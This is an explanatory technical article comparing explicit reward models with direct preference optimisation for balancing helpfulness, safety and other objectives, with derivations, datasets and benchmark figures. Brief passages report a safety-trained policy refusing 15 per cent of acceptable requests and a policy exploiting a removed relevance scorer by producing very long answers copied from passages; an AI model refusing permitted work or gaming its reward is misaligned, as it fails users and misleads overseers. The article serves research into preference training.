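# Explicit reward models and direct preference methods for balancing several objectives

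## Two ways to train on preferences, and the flexibility argument

A language model that has only been pre-trained continues text. It does not reliably answer questions, and it has not been trained on which of two acceptable answers people prefer. Developers address this in post-training, which includes learning from human preferences. People compare responses, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they favour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the technique as an answer to problems whose goal is hard to specify. Preference training drew most of the interest in post-training in early 2023, but Lambert now counts it as one of three components, alongside fine-tuning on written examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

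Developers can train a language model on preference comparisons in two ways. In the older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that score well. Direct preference methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these methods, DPO.

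One reason to keep the reward model, despite the added complexity, is flexibility. A developer could score helpfulness, safety and brevity separately, and change how the scores combine without collecting new judgments. Whether this is an advantage over DPO depends as much on what the labels contain as on the training method.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Both methods train on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, two responses to it, and a label that records which response someone preferred. The preferred response is usually written $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine yields up to 36 pairs.

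Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. Both routes normally rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, a single number, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

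Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a chance of about 95 per cent. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change these chances, so preferences determine rewards only up to a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. InstructGPT's reward model is shifted so that human-written demonstrations score zero on average, and DPO depends entirely on the same freedom to shift rewards.

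Fitting a reward model $r_\phi$ means choosing its parameters $\phi$ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

A pair adds 0.31 to this loss if the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number.

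In the second stage the language model goes by the name of policy, meaning a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as an anchor. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

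The subtracted term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used 0.05, and 0.0325 with larger reward models of 70 billion parameters, which benefited from a weaker penalty.

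This objective cannot be differentiated directly because text consists of discrete tokens, so the standard way to optimise it is with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In PPO, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and each response's score is the reward model's output minus the KL penalty. PPO then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected. Another network, the value model, predicts the expected score, and a clipping rule keeps each update small.

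### How DPO absorbs the reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and the same Bradley-Terry assumption. Its key step is to solve the objective on paper instead of by trial and error. For a single prompt, a little algebra turns the quantity to maximise into

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

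The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of the response's reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one.

This closed form is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and is expensive even to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

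$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\Big)$$

The first two logarithms combine into a log-ratio, so any reward function can be written as $\beta$ times the log-ratio between its optimal policy and the reference model, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so this last term cancels.

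A small example shows the cancelling. Suppose there are only two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy then gives them probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27, so the log-ratios are about 0.38 and −0.62. Neither log-ratio equals its response's reward, but they differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

What remains is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and to fit it to the recorded choices as one would fit a reward model. With $s_\theta(x,y)$ standing for $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the loss is

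$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step widens the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, most strongly for pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly.

Direct preference methods do without much of the RLHF apparatus, including the sampling of new responses during training, the value network and the separate reward model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Only the policy and the reference model remain. Lambert notes in his book chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that one can compute the reference model's probabilities for the whole dataset before training, which halves peak memory use.

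DPO still learns a reward. The policy defines the implicit reward $s_\theta(x,y)$ through its own probabilities, which Lambert notes people often miss. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model can be expressed by some policy, up to a shift for each prompt. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that with unlimited data the two routes reach equally good policies if both networks can represent the truth, though accuracy can differ if they can't. Even when the policies are equally good, DPO uses the same parameters for the score and the text, so nobody can change the reward without retraining the policy or adding something to it.

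### Several objectives at once

So far there has been one reward. An objective is one quality that training should improve, such as helpfulness, safety or brevity, and objectives often conflict: the most helpful answer to a question about mixing chemicals may not be the safest. RLHF with several objectives fits one reward model to each, $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and then needs a combination rule, a function that turns the scores into the single number that reinforcement learning requires. According to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, most systems use linear weighting:

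$$r(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y), \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_n = 1$$

Suppose four trained policies have the following average scores out of ten. The last three columns give the weighted total for different weights on helpfulness and safety, excluding the KL penalty.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Safety | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | **7.8** | 4.2 |
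| B | 7 | 7 | **7.0** | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.2 | **7.8** |
| D | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Nobody should choose D, since B is better on both objectives. A, B and C make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Choosing among them is a value judgment, which the weights express. A is the best choice when helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight, C when it has less than one third, and B in between.

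### The flexibility argument

The flexibility argument for explicit reward models combines four claims. Each can be true or false independently of the others, so each needs its own test.

1. A developer can change the balance between objectives without new labels. The scores stay as they are; only the weights change, and reinforcement learning runs again. The test is whether the new policy moves along the Pareto front as the new weights intend, and whether a direct method with access to the same labels could have made the same move.

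2. The combination rule can take any form. PPO needs one number per response and is indifferent to where the number comes from. In the example above, a developer could ask for the most helpful policy with a safety score of at least 5, which selects B without naming any weights. This freedom matters only if such rules lead to better results than linear weighting, and if direct methods cannot use them.

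3. The balance can shift while training runs. RLHF scores fresh responses in every batch, so a developer who sees the safety score sinking can raise its weight before the next batch. Standard DPO works through a dataset whose labels were complete before training began. Evidence for this claim would have to show that a moving balance beats a well-chosen fixed one.

4. The scorer can serve other policies and go on being useful after training. A reward model reads a prompt and a response, whoever wrote the response. What needs testing is how far its scores remain accurate on text unlike its training data, the very worry that motivates the KL penalty.

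The InstructGPT project, which had no special interest in flexibility, provides early evidence that reward models are reusable. Its developers trained a single reward model with 6 billion parameters and used it for policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion. They also used it to select among versions of models that had never gone through reinforcement learning, including baselines trained on other groups' public datasets. After training, one can also sample several responses to a prompt and return the one that the reward model scores highest. An implicit reward can rank responses too, but calculating it requires both the trained policy and its reference model.

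The claim that separate reward models make it easier to change the balance between objectives has the clearest advocates in print. Zhou and colleagues report that adjusting the models' weights allows flexible customisation, and they credit the idea to work by Ji, Wu and Ramé with their respective colleagues. Ramé's group proposed training a collection of policies so that users with different priorities could choose among them. Lambert's 2024 Interconnects newsletter post, *Why reward models are key for alignment*, defends reward models for other reasons. They give researchers an easy way to audit what preference training rewards, and they return graded scores, whereas DPO sorts each pair into good and bad. The post supports reusing the reward model but does not mention balancing objectives, so it supports only part of the flexibility argument.

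Zhou and colleagues set out the case for flexibility but favor direct methods. They find reinforcement learning unstable and computationally demanding, especially when objectives conflict and each choice of weights requires another run. They propose an extension of DPO to several objectives that, by their account, traces a Pareto front with a third of the computation. Rafailov and colleagues had already argued that DPO is simpler because it requires no sampling during fine-tuning and little tuning of settings. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also cites lower complexity and more stable training. Lambert reports that developers of leading models use direct methods extensively because they are simple, but he expects investment to return to reinforcement learning, since reasoning models depend on it anyway. A laboratory that already maintains the infrastructure for reinforcement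 learning saves less by using DPO than it would have in 2023.

### What a single overall label hides

All four claims depend on having a separate score for each quality. Many preference datasets contain only one overall label per pair, which doesn't show how the labeller traded one quality against another.

Suppose a labeller compares two responses to a question about medication, one detailed but missing a warning, the other cautious and vague. She prefers the detailed one. She may have thought the missing warning trivial, or thought it serious but cared more about detail, and her label would be the same either way. For example, if the detailed response leads by 4 on helpfulness and trails by 2 on safety, and she weights the two equally, its overall lead is $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 2 = 1$. Another labeller who sees a helpfulness lead of 2 and a safety deficit of 3, with weights of 0.8 and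 0.2, also gets $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$. The Bradley-Terry model gives both labellers a 73 per cent chance of choosing the detailed response.

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not help separate the objectives. Even unlimited data can only determine the overall reward $r$, up to the usual shift. For any "helpfulness" score $r_1$ and any positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, we can define a "safety" score $r_2 = (r - w_1 r_1)/w_2$ that, combined with $r_1$, reproduces every preference perfectly. No algorithm that relies only on these labels can distinguish this decomposition from the true one.

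The InstructGPT project shows why the missing information matters. Contractors labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations the instruction was reversed. The same person could therefore have correctly given the same two responses opposite labels in the two phases. Someone who later received only the training pairs could not convert them to the priorities used in the evaluations.

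Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *JudgeProfile* by asking 21 language models to pick the better response in 50,013 pairs and, separately, to compare the responses on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. Two models were badly swayed by the order of presentation and were left out. Among the other 19, two judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9 per cent of the attribute comparisons. On one pair of home-workout plans, the judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, although all 19 found the same plan more specific and all 18 who gave a consistent answer found the other more insightful. Much of the disagreement therefore came from how the judges weighed the attributes. Some came from real differences in perception, especially on factual accuracy, where judges who chose different winners agreed only 64.2 per cent of the time. The evidence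 on people points the same way, but it is thin, with seven raters and 23 selected cases.

The problem is worse when a dataset mixes labels that people gave for different reasons. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is absent from the reward model's input. Their main example is Anthropic's public preference dataset, where raters judged one part for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. If the parts are merged without a marker, the criterion behind each label becomes hidden context. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others, regardless of the margin. If 80 per cent of labels slightly favour a response over its rival and 20 per cent reject it as disastrous, the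 response still ranks higher. The balance between objectives therefore depends on how many labels of each sort the dataset contains, and perhaps nobody chose that mix deliberately. They also show that estimating a spread of scores for each response, instead of one score, can reveal where the criteria conflict. It does not recover the weights that any labeller had in mind.

Recovering the balance takes additional information, and several groups have gathered some:

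- For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators wrote down why they preferred a response, and a language model sorted the reasons. Qualities close to the dataset's own list, such as correctness and clarity, appeared in 90.1 per cent of the justifications, and matters of style in 5.9 per cent.
- *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compares overall scores with separate ratings for ten types of error. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistency counted for much less. The separate ratings were not clean either, since annotators struggled to keep individual errors apart from their general impression.
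- Cao and colleagues fitted weights to the attribute comparisons they had already collected. This raised the judges' average agreement with outside reference labels from 66.48 to 71.97 per cent, without any change to the models.

In the last case overall labels did reveal priorities, but only because separate judgments of each attribute stood beside them.

A reward model with a single output has the same limitations as DPO when it is trained on the same overall labels. It learns the same unknown mixture of objectives, and its owner has no safety weight to increase. The proof about Borda count concerns explicit reward functions, but it also applies to DPO under the same idealised conditions, because DPO maximises the same Bradley-Terry likelihood. Conversely, a team that has separate labels for helpfulness and safety can use them with either method. An experiment that trains reward models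 on separate labels and DPO on overall ones would mostly measure the value of the labels, so a fair test of the flexibility argument has to give both methods the same data.

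## How a reward model scores each objective separately

A team that wants one score per objective first needs separate labels for each objective. Annotators can compare responses on one quality at a time, rate each response on several scales, or mark the passages that contain a particular kind of error. A developer can also write criteria and have a language model check responses against them. Each kind of label produces a different kind of score, which matters when the team weighs one score against another.

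### Separate comparisons for helpfulness and safety

For *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited more than 70 crowdworkers to judge a language model's answers to provocative questions. The crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as self-harm and privacy violation, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness. The full dataset contains 361,903 comparisons for each quality.

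The team trained two models on a smaller release of about 30,000 comparisons. One is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model for helpfulness. The other, a cost model $C$, returns a number that rises with harm. Its loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_s)\big)\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer in a pair, $y_s$ is the less harmful one, and $s(y)$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second pushes the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Suppose a safe answer has a cost of −1 and an unsafe one has a cost of 1. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the second, summed over the two answers, from 0.63 to 2.15. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe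 and unsafe answers on the cost scale but has no particular meaning on the helpfulness scale.

On held-out data, the sign of the cost matched the safety label 95.62 per cent of the time. The cost model picked the more harmful of two answers in 74.37 per cent of pairs, and the helpfulness model picked the more helpful answer in 78.13 per cent.

People also find these comparisons hard. In the full dataset, crowdworkers agreed on 62.39 per cent of the helpfulness comparisons and 60.91 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons, compared with 81.68 per cent of the safety labels. Judging both qualities at once seems to be even harder. In the companion project *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement was 69.00 per cent for helpfulness and 66.53 per cent for safety when annotators judged them separately, but 61.65 per cent when they gave a single judgment on both.

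*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor dataset with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. The same answers have separate preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and a single label that trades the two off, so researchers can change the type of label while keeping the text the same. The team also checked the cost model's zero point against people's safety grades and found that it fell between grades 3 and 4, where their scale divides unsafe from safe. *GD²PO* (2026) uses helpfulness and safety reward models trained on these labels.

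### Several ratings from one network

Annotators can also rate a response by itself. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), they rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) repeated this for *HelpSteer2*, with better responses and at least three annotators for each. *HelpSteer2* contains 21,362 responses, each rated from 0 to 4 on all five attributes.

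The reward model for such data has a final layer that outputs five numbers instead of one. Training minimises the squared difference between these numbers and the human ratings. The loss needs only one response at a time, so the model learns what counts as a 3 for correctness as well as which of two responses is more correct.

The team measured agreement between annotators with weighted kappa, which equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465 at first. Clearer guidelines, repeated reviews and the removal of about half of all annotations raised it to 0.791. Agreement on coherence and complexity ended at just 0.43, so two of the model's five outputs are based on less consistent ratings.

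### Scores for parts of a response

A long answer may contain one false sentence among ten true ones, and a single number for the whole answer gives no indication of where the fault lies. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the errors in answers to factual questions that came with reference passages. The team then trained three scorers on about 2,800 annotated examples:

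- The relevance scorer returns +1 or −1 for each sub-sentence, meaning a stretch of text between commas or semicolons. A −1 stands for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. It was right 69.6 per cent of the time.
- The factuality scorer compares each sentence with the passages and returns −1 if it finds an incorrect or unverifiable claim. Its accuracy was 77.8 per cent.
- The completeness scorer returns one number for the whole answer. It picked the more complete of two answers in 70.9 per cent of cases.

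During reinforcement learning, the language model receives each score at the end of the segment it concerns, so a penalty for a false claim comes right after the sentence containing it. The team also trained an ordinary reward model on overall preferences from the same group of annotators, and it predicted those preferences correctly only 57.2 per cent of the time. Annotators took about six minutes per question to give either the detailed labels or the overall preferences.

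Annotators did not check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, and the factuality scorer was not trained to score those sentences. Its scores for irrelevant sentences are therefore extrapolated from other kinds of text.

### Written rules and rubrics

Human annotators can miss a requirement that nobody spelled out. At OpenAI, some annotators ranking answers to people at risk of self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help people in other countries. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) replaced most of this labelling with written rules that a language model checks.

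The rules consist of propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". For each proposition, a grader model reads the conversation and answers yes or no, and the probability it gives to "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$. The rules then describe which combinations are ideal, which are less good and which are unacceptable for each kind of request. A refusal without judgmental language ranks above one with it, and both rank above an answer that supplies the forbidden content. The total reward adds the weighted features to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

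$$R_{\text{tot}} = R_{\text{rm}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

To find the weights, the team had a language model write four responses to each prompt, typically one ideal response, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one. Whenever response $a$ should rank above response $b$, the pair adds $\max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a))$ to the loss. A lead of 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, and a lead of 1 or more adds nothing. Each kind of request has only 18 to 23 features, so about 300 prompts per category are enough and the fit takes minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. If the safety policy changes, a developer can edit the rules and fit the weights again without collecting new preferences from people.

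The grader has to be accurate, though. The largest model judged 93.63 per cent of propositions correctly, the next largest 74.84 per cent, and the smallest 43.78 per cent, which is worse than chance. Policies trained with weaker graders also refused acceptable requests more often.

In a human evaluation, the policy trained with the rules avoided disallowed content in 97.27 per cent of cases and unnecessary refusals in 97.01 per cent. A policy whose reward model was trained on human safety labels never produced disallowed content, but it refused 15 per cent of acceptable requests. The rules are therefore better if both goals matter equally, and the human labels are better if only avoiding disallowed content matters. Both policies were trained using RLHF with PPO, so the experiment compares rules with labels and does not show whether DPO would have done worse.

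Rubric-based rewards take the same approach beyond safety. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good response, and a language model grades the response against them. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 work on producing rubrics and combining the grades. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) deals with combining grades and cites work on producing rubrics, including *OpenRubrics*, which generates rubrics synthetically at scale. A rubric score can be wrong because the criteria are poor or because the grader misapplies good ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts the mistakes of rubric-based judges by type and adds a category for mistakes with causes outside the rubric.

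### ArmoRM: nineteen scores and a gate

ArmoRM, the Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, is the most explicit attempt to build a general reward model from named parts. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it in three steps, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" starts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model that others had already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. It freezes this model and adds a linear layer with 19 outputs, one for each kind of rating in eight datasets. The outputs include HelpSteer's five attributes, truthfulness and honesty from UltraFeedback (a dataset that GPT-4 rated), a safety label from BeaverTails, and code readability. No response has all 19 ratings, so the loss includes only the ratings available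 for each response. Ratings preserve how much better one response is than another. Preference labels discard this information, so a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Most of the 19 scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. The second step therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

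The ArmoRM team chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, $\lambda_i$ would be the covariance of the uncorrected score and verbosity, divided by the variance of verbosity. Suppose $\lambda_i$ is 0.4 for correctness. A long response with a correctness score of 0.8 and a verbosity score of 0.9 drops to 0.44, while a shorter one with scores of 0.7 and 0.5 drops to 0.50 and now ranks higher.

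The third step combines the corrected scores into one reward, their weighted sum. A small network, the gate, takes the frozen model's representation of the prompt and returns 19 non-negative weights that sum to one. A prompt that invites a dangerous answer should get a large weight on safety, and a maths problem a small one. The gate does not receive the response, so all responses to a prompt get the same weights. Only the gate is trained in this step, on overall preference pairs from ten datasets.

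In the flexibility argument, a developer sets the weights, but in ArmoRM the gate sets them according to whatever priorities the ten datasets contain. This brings back the problem of mixed labels at a later stage. A developer can replace the gate's weights because the 19 scores remain available, but the published accuracy figures would no longer apply.

Those figures come from RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. The overall column gives half weight to the prior sets, a collection of older test data.

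| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior sets | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| Bradley-Terry model, 8 billion | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 | 83.6 |
| HelpSteer2 model, 340 billion | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 67.4 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 | 84.2 |

ArmoRM beat the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network by 5.4 points and nearly matched a model more than 40 times its size. With the prior sets excluded, Wang, Dong and colleagues report scores of 90.8 for ArmoRM and 92.0 for their own model. The results do not include a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights or without the length correction, so the 5.4-point gain could come from the gate, the ratings or the additional training data.

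ArmoRM ranked first on RewardBench when it was released, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the ranking from September 2025, when ArmoRM was 24th and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was 11th. The Skywork model is the same size as ArmoRM, but it was trained on 80,000 preference pairs and gives a single score. The two differ in base model and data, so their ranks do not isolate the effect of having separate scores. They do suggest that a reward model can predict overall preferences well without separate scores.

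Newer benchmarks are harder, but they still mostly test how well the total reward ranks responses. In five of the six parts of RewardBench 2, a model has to find the one good response among four, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time instead of 50. A high score there is no evidence that the output labelled "honesty" measures honesty. RMB, one of the benchmarks that *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes, comes closer to testing the separate scores because it is built around helpfulness and harmlessness as distinct objectives.

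### Why a weight of 0.5 means little by itself

If a developer has one Bradley-Terry model for helpfulness and another for safety, giving each a weight of 0.5 does not guarantee an equal balance, because the two scores have no common unit.

The scores have arbitrary zero points. Since the constant in a Bradley-Terry reward can differ from prompt to prompt, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another, as Wang, Dong and colleagues point out. This does not affect linear weighting of responses to the same prompt, because the constant shifts all their totals equally. But under a threshold rule, such as a requirement that safety be at least 5, the same response could pass or fail depending on a constant that the training data does not determine.

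The spread of each objective's scores affects how much it counts in a linearly weighted total. In a Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' scores gives the probability that one is preferred, so its size reflects how consistently annotators chose, not how much the difference between the responses matters. If annotators agree more about safety than about helpfulness, safety scores will spread more widely, and safety will count for more in the total even if nobody chose to give it more weight.

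For example, suppose helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4 and safety scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. One response scores 2 points higher than another on helpfulness, which is half a standard deviation, and 1 point lower on safety, which is two standard deviations. With a weight of 0.5 on each raw score, the first response's total is higher by $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. If the developer first divides each score by its standard deviation, the first response's total is lower by 0.75.

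Standardising, as in this example, is the simplest remedy. For PPO, Wang, Dong and colleagues subtracted the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses from the reward, then divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The choice of reference responses matters because almost every response to a harmless prompt is safe. The safety scores of such responses barely differ, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation would turn trivial differences into large ones.

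Absolute ratings are another remedy. A model that predicts ratings from 0 to 4 has a fixed scale, so its scores can be compared across prompts. This works best within one dataset, because the same score may not mean the same thing in another. ArmoRM's developers rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1 but kept HelpSteer's helpfulness and UltraFeedback's helpfulness as separate outputs, because human annotators rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, under different instructions.

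A developer can also anchor the scale at a meaningful point, as the BeaverTails cost model does with the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. To compare rewards across prompts, Mu and colleagues subtracted the reward of each prompt's ideal response from the rewards of its other responses, so that zero always meant "as good as the ideal".

Finally, one can learn the weights on the scores from data. ArmoRM trains its gate on overall preferences, and OpenAI fits its rule weights to target rankings. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes MetaMetrics, which combines existing reward models by calibrating them on preference data. The fitted weights are specific to the scores they were fitted with. If OpenAI's team replaced the helpfulness model, $R_{\text{rm}}$ would have a different spread and the team would have to refit the rule weights.

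Standardising the scores makes a weight of 0.5 refer to typical differences between responses, and fitting to people's preferences builds in their priorities. None of these methods establishes how much helpfulness a gain in safety is worth, so someone still has to decide whether those priorities are right.

When a reward model scores parts of a response, an objective's influence depends on how often its score is counted as well as on its weight. Wu and colleagues gave relevance and completeness the same weight, 0.3, but their reward adds the relevance score for every sub-sentence and the completeness score once per answer. In an answer with ten sub-sentences, relevance can contribute anything from −3 to 3 before discounting over time.

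### When the scores move together

Separate outputs do not guarantee separate qualities. In HelpSteer2, the human ratings for helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, which means that either one accounts for about 89 per cent of the variation in the other. The team's formula for overall quality is

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

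This nominally balances three objectives, but 76 per cent of the weight (1.45 of 1.90 points) goes to helpfulness and correctness, whose ratings are nearly interchangeable. Shifting weight from correctness to helpfulness would change few rankings.

The correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings may be real, since wrong answers seldom help anyone. It may also arise because an annotator's general impression of a response influences every rating, a problem also suggested by the previous section's evidence on separate error ratings. The correlation alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Either way, the developer has less control than the number of weights suggests, because making a policy more correct but no more helpful requires responses on which the two ratings differ, and there are few of these.

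Harm categories overlap as well. Ji, Hong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime. Adding a separate penalty for each category would punish a fraudulent answer twice. In the BeaverTails experiments, a policy trained with the single cost model beat the original model on harmlessness in 82.57 per cent of comparisons, against 59.07 per cent for a policy trained on the average of 14 category classifiers. Ji, Liu and colleagues suggest that the overlaps caused the gap, because an answer that falls into several categories is not necessarily worse than one that falls into only one.

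Length is the most common reason that scores for different objectives are correlated. Longer answers are often more complete, and a scorer can also learn to reward length itself. The strength of the correlation depends on the data. Verbosity had a correlation of 0.26 with helpfulness in HelpSteer but only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, where stronger models wrote the responses.

When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 without changing the other weights, average answer length rose by 46 per cent. The share of sentences that the factuality scorer accepted rose from 76 to 86 per cent, and the share of sub-sentences that the relevance scorer accepted fell from 64 to 43 per cent. Changing one weight moved all three scores because supporting detail lowers the relevance score and raises the other two. Removing the relevance scorer produced very long answers that copied large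 parts of the passages.

ArmoRM's correction removes only the average correlation with length. A score that has zero correlation with length across UltraFeedback can still correlate positively on coding questions and negatively on casual chat. The correction also removes credit for useful detail in long answers, because it does not distinguish detail from padding. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) instead trains a reward model with several scoring heads, or experts, and penalises correlation between the experts' reward differences. This encourages the experts to pick up distinct signals, but someone must study what each expert rewards before the signals can be named.

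### What an auditor can read from the scores

When a reward model scores each objective separately, an auditor can calculate how much each one contributed to a decision, which isn't possible with a single total. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a high score that comes 40 per cent from helpfulness and 60 per cent from length. An auditor who found this pattern would know the model had a length bias, and the developer could then reduce the weight on length.

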